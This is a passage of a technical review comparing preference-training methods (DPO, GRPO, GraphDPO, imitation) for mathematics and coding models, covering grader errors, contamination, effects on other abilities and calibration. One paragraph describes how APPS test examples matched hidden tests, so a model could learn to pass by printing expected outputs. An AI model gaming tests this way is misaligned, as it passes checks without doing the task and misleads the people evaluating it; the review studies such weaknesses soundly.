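The corrections affect the scoring of only 0.4% of the answers, but they could shift a comparison by more than 0.4 points. The answers came from 15 combinations of model and test set, with 3,840 answers in each. If the corrections were spread evenly, they would add 0.4 points to every score and change no ranking. If they had all fallen in one combination, its score would have risen by 6.2 points. The researchers warn that trained and untrained models may be affected differently, because training can change how a model formats its answers.

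Regrading corrected the scores, but the faulty grader had also supplied the rewards when the researchers trained the Geometry3K models with GRPO, so its errors had already affected their training. If a developer used the same grader to build preference pairs, correct answers with degree signs would end up among the rejected ones, and the developer would have to rebuild the pairs and train again.

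To check whether the trained model is better or only scores higher, a developer can save the answers from before and after training and grade both sets with a different grader. If the gain is much smaller under the second grader, a person should read the answers on which the two graders disagree. The choice of grader can matter a great deal, as it did in Yeh and Li's comparison of cleaning methods.

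The weakness can also be in the test items. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) noticed that the examples in the problem descriptions of APPS, a programming benchmark, were identical to the hidden tests. A program could pass by printing the expected outputs instead of solving the problem, and a model that learned this in training could do the same on new test problems. The researchers removed the examples from both the training and test problems.

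### Fixed pairs, refreshed pairs and RLVR

A higher score on clean test items does not show that fixed pairs were the best use of the graded problems. Lanchantin and colleagues tried fixed pairs, pairs refreshed at every step, pairs refreshed less often, and GRPO. AMC23 is a small set of competition problems.

| Training | New answers | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
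| DPO, fixed pairs | Once | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, refreshed pairs | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, refreshed pairs | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, refreshed pairs | Every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Fixed pairs gave only about half the gain on Math500 that fresh answers did. The four methods with fresh answers differ by less than two points, which is within the uncertainty, so the age of the answers seems to matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Refreshing the answers every 100 steps was enough for mathematics, and it lets the developer generate them in large parallel batches. For general chat, training was too unstable at that interval, so the researchers refreshed every 5 or 10 steps.

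Contamination may have increased the Math500 scores. Lambert reports that NuminaMath overlaps with MATH, the source of Math500, and Lanchantin and colleagues don't mention removing the overlapping questions when they describe their filtering. But every method used the same training collection, and fixed pairs also came last on the other two tests, so the overlap probably doesn't explain why they did worse.

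Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with two small Qwen3 models, a reasoning model for mathematics and an instruction-following model for programming. For DPO, they paired the best and worst of eight fresh answers to each problem.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 32.8% | 44.2% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 84.2% | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| GRPO | 85.6% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
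| DPO, refreshed pairs | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

DPO and GRPO again had similar scores. Better mathematics probably doesn't explain all of the gain on MATH-500. The starting model was trained to write out long chains of reasoning, and the researchers limited answers to 2,000 tokens. If the test used the same limit, the model could gain many points just by learning to finish its answers within it.

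GraphDPO, the researchers' own method, uses all eight answers. Let $s_i$ be β times the change in answer $i$'s log-probability since training began. When answers are simply right or wrong, each right answer contributes the loss

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{k\,\text{wrong}}e^{s_k}}$$

The pens question would give five such terms, each comparing one right answer with all three wrong ones. With one right and one wrong answer, the formula reduces to DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues also used every answer, averaging the ordinary DPO loss over all possible pairs, but found no substantial change from using one random pair. The two experiments used different models and losses, so it isn't clear whether GraphDPO's advantage would appear elsewhere.

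An older comparison by Ivison and colleagues also found an advantage for fresh answers, but a smaller one. They trained DPO on preference pairs and used the same pairs to train a reward model for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that predates GRPO. Across five datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO. It was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning, which may explain their higher reasoning scores.

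### What the rejected answers add

A developer could skip the rejected answers if imitating correct ones worked equally well. Liu and colleagues' results favour DPO over imitation, but their imitation runs used reference solutions, while DPO used the model's own answers. The source of the solutions can itself have a large effect on accuracy. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to imitate GSM8K's written solutions, and its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. In a separate run, training the model on its own correct solutions, along with examples for other tasks, raised accuracy to 94.6%.

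Xie and colleagues compared imitation, DPO and GRPO on the same 35,000 training questions from seven benchmarks. Imitation had the highest average accuracy at 82.0%, followed by DPO at 81.3% and GRPO at 80.6%. So the rejected answers used in DPO added nothing, but they were not the model's own mistakes. The researchers drew a wrong label at random for tasks with a fixed set of labels, and used an empty string for GSM8K and TriviaQA.

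Rejecting an empty string teaches the model almost nothing about arithmetic. In such a pair for the pens question, the chosen solution ends in 43, but a solution ending in 77 would also be better than an empty string. Pang and colleagues rejected real errors, so their experiment is a better guide. The rejected answers helped considerably, but only when training included the extra term that keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling.

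### Effects on other abilities

Gains in one area don't reliably spread to others, and training can damage abilities that the pairs don't cover. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on chat, its Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training only on mathematics raised the score on ArenaHard, a chat test, from 27.8 to 34.9, perhaps because that test includes mathematics and programming questions. The order of training also mattered. A model that scored 58.7% on Math500 fell to 33.3% after it was then trained on chat. Training on both at once gave 57.3% on Math500 and 57.1 on ArenaHard, so mixing the data avoided most of the loss.

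Ivison and colleagues tested fixed pairs much like those built from benchmark errors, each with one right and one wrong solution to a mathematics problem. About 7,000 pairs raised their model's reasoning score from 47.8 to 49.7 and its coding score from 45.1 to 46.6. But its truthfulness score fell from 56.6 to 54.7, and the average over all categories rose by only 0.1.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, training on verifiable mathematics with fresh answers also made the model's output less varied. The entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly the model spreads them, fell sharply with both DPO and GRPO. The researchers couldn't measure this for fixed pairs because those runs generated no new answers. A less varied model yields fewer pairs for the next round. With refreshed pairs, the answers sometimes became very short and less accurate. The risk was greater when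 the researchers trained faster or never updated the starting model.

### Effects on confidence

A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. For tasks with fixed labels, Xie and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave the chosen label relative to the others. For open answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave "Yes" and "No".

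They sorted the answers into ten groups of equal size by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. They also measured AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A model that gave every answer 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would have no calibration error, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

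| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

After DPO, the model's confidence was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this, fell most on GSM8K, from 0.773 to 0.629. Calibration error improved, falling from 0.163 to 0.117, so the paper's abstract is right that DPO made confidence less reliable only as measured by AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy, since a model that is almost always certain looks better calibrated when it is right more often.

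The researchers argue that DPO causes overconfidence because its loss rewards a wider gap between two answers, whereas imitation makes the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs in the data. The argument should also apply to pairs with real errors, but the effect may differ in size. On GSM8K, where the damage was greatest, the rejected solutions were empty, so those pairs contained no wrong solution to compare with the right one.

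A developer can check this with little extra work by measuring both quantities before and after training. Xie and colleagues recommend ending training with a short round in which the model imitates its own correct answers. This worked well on the original Qwen3 model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, but they report no test of it after DPO.
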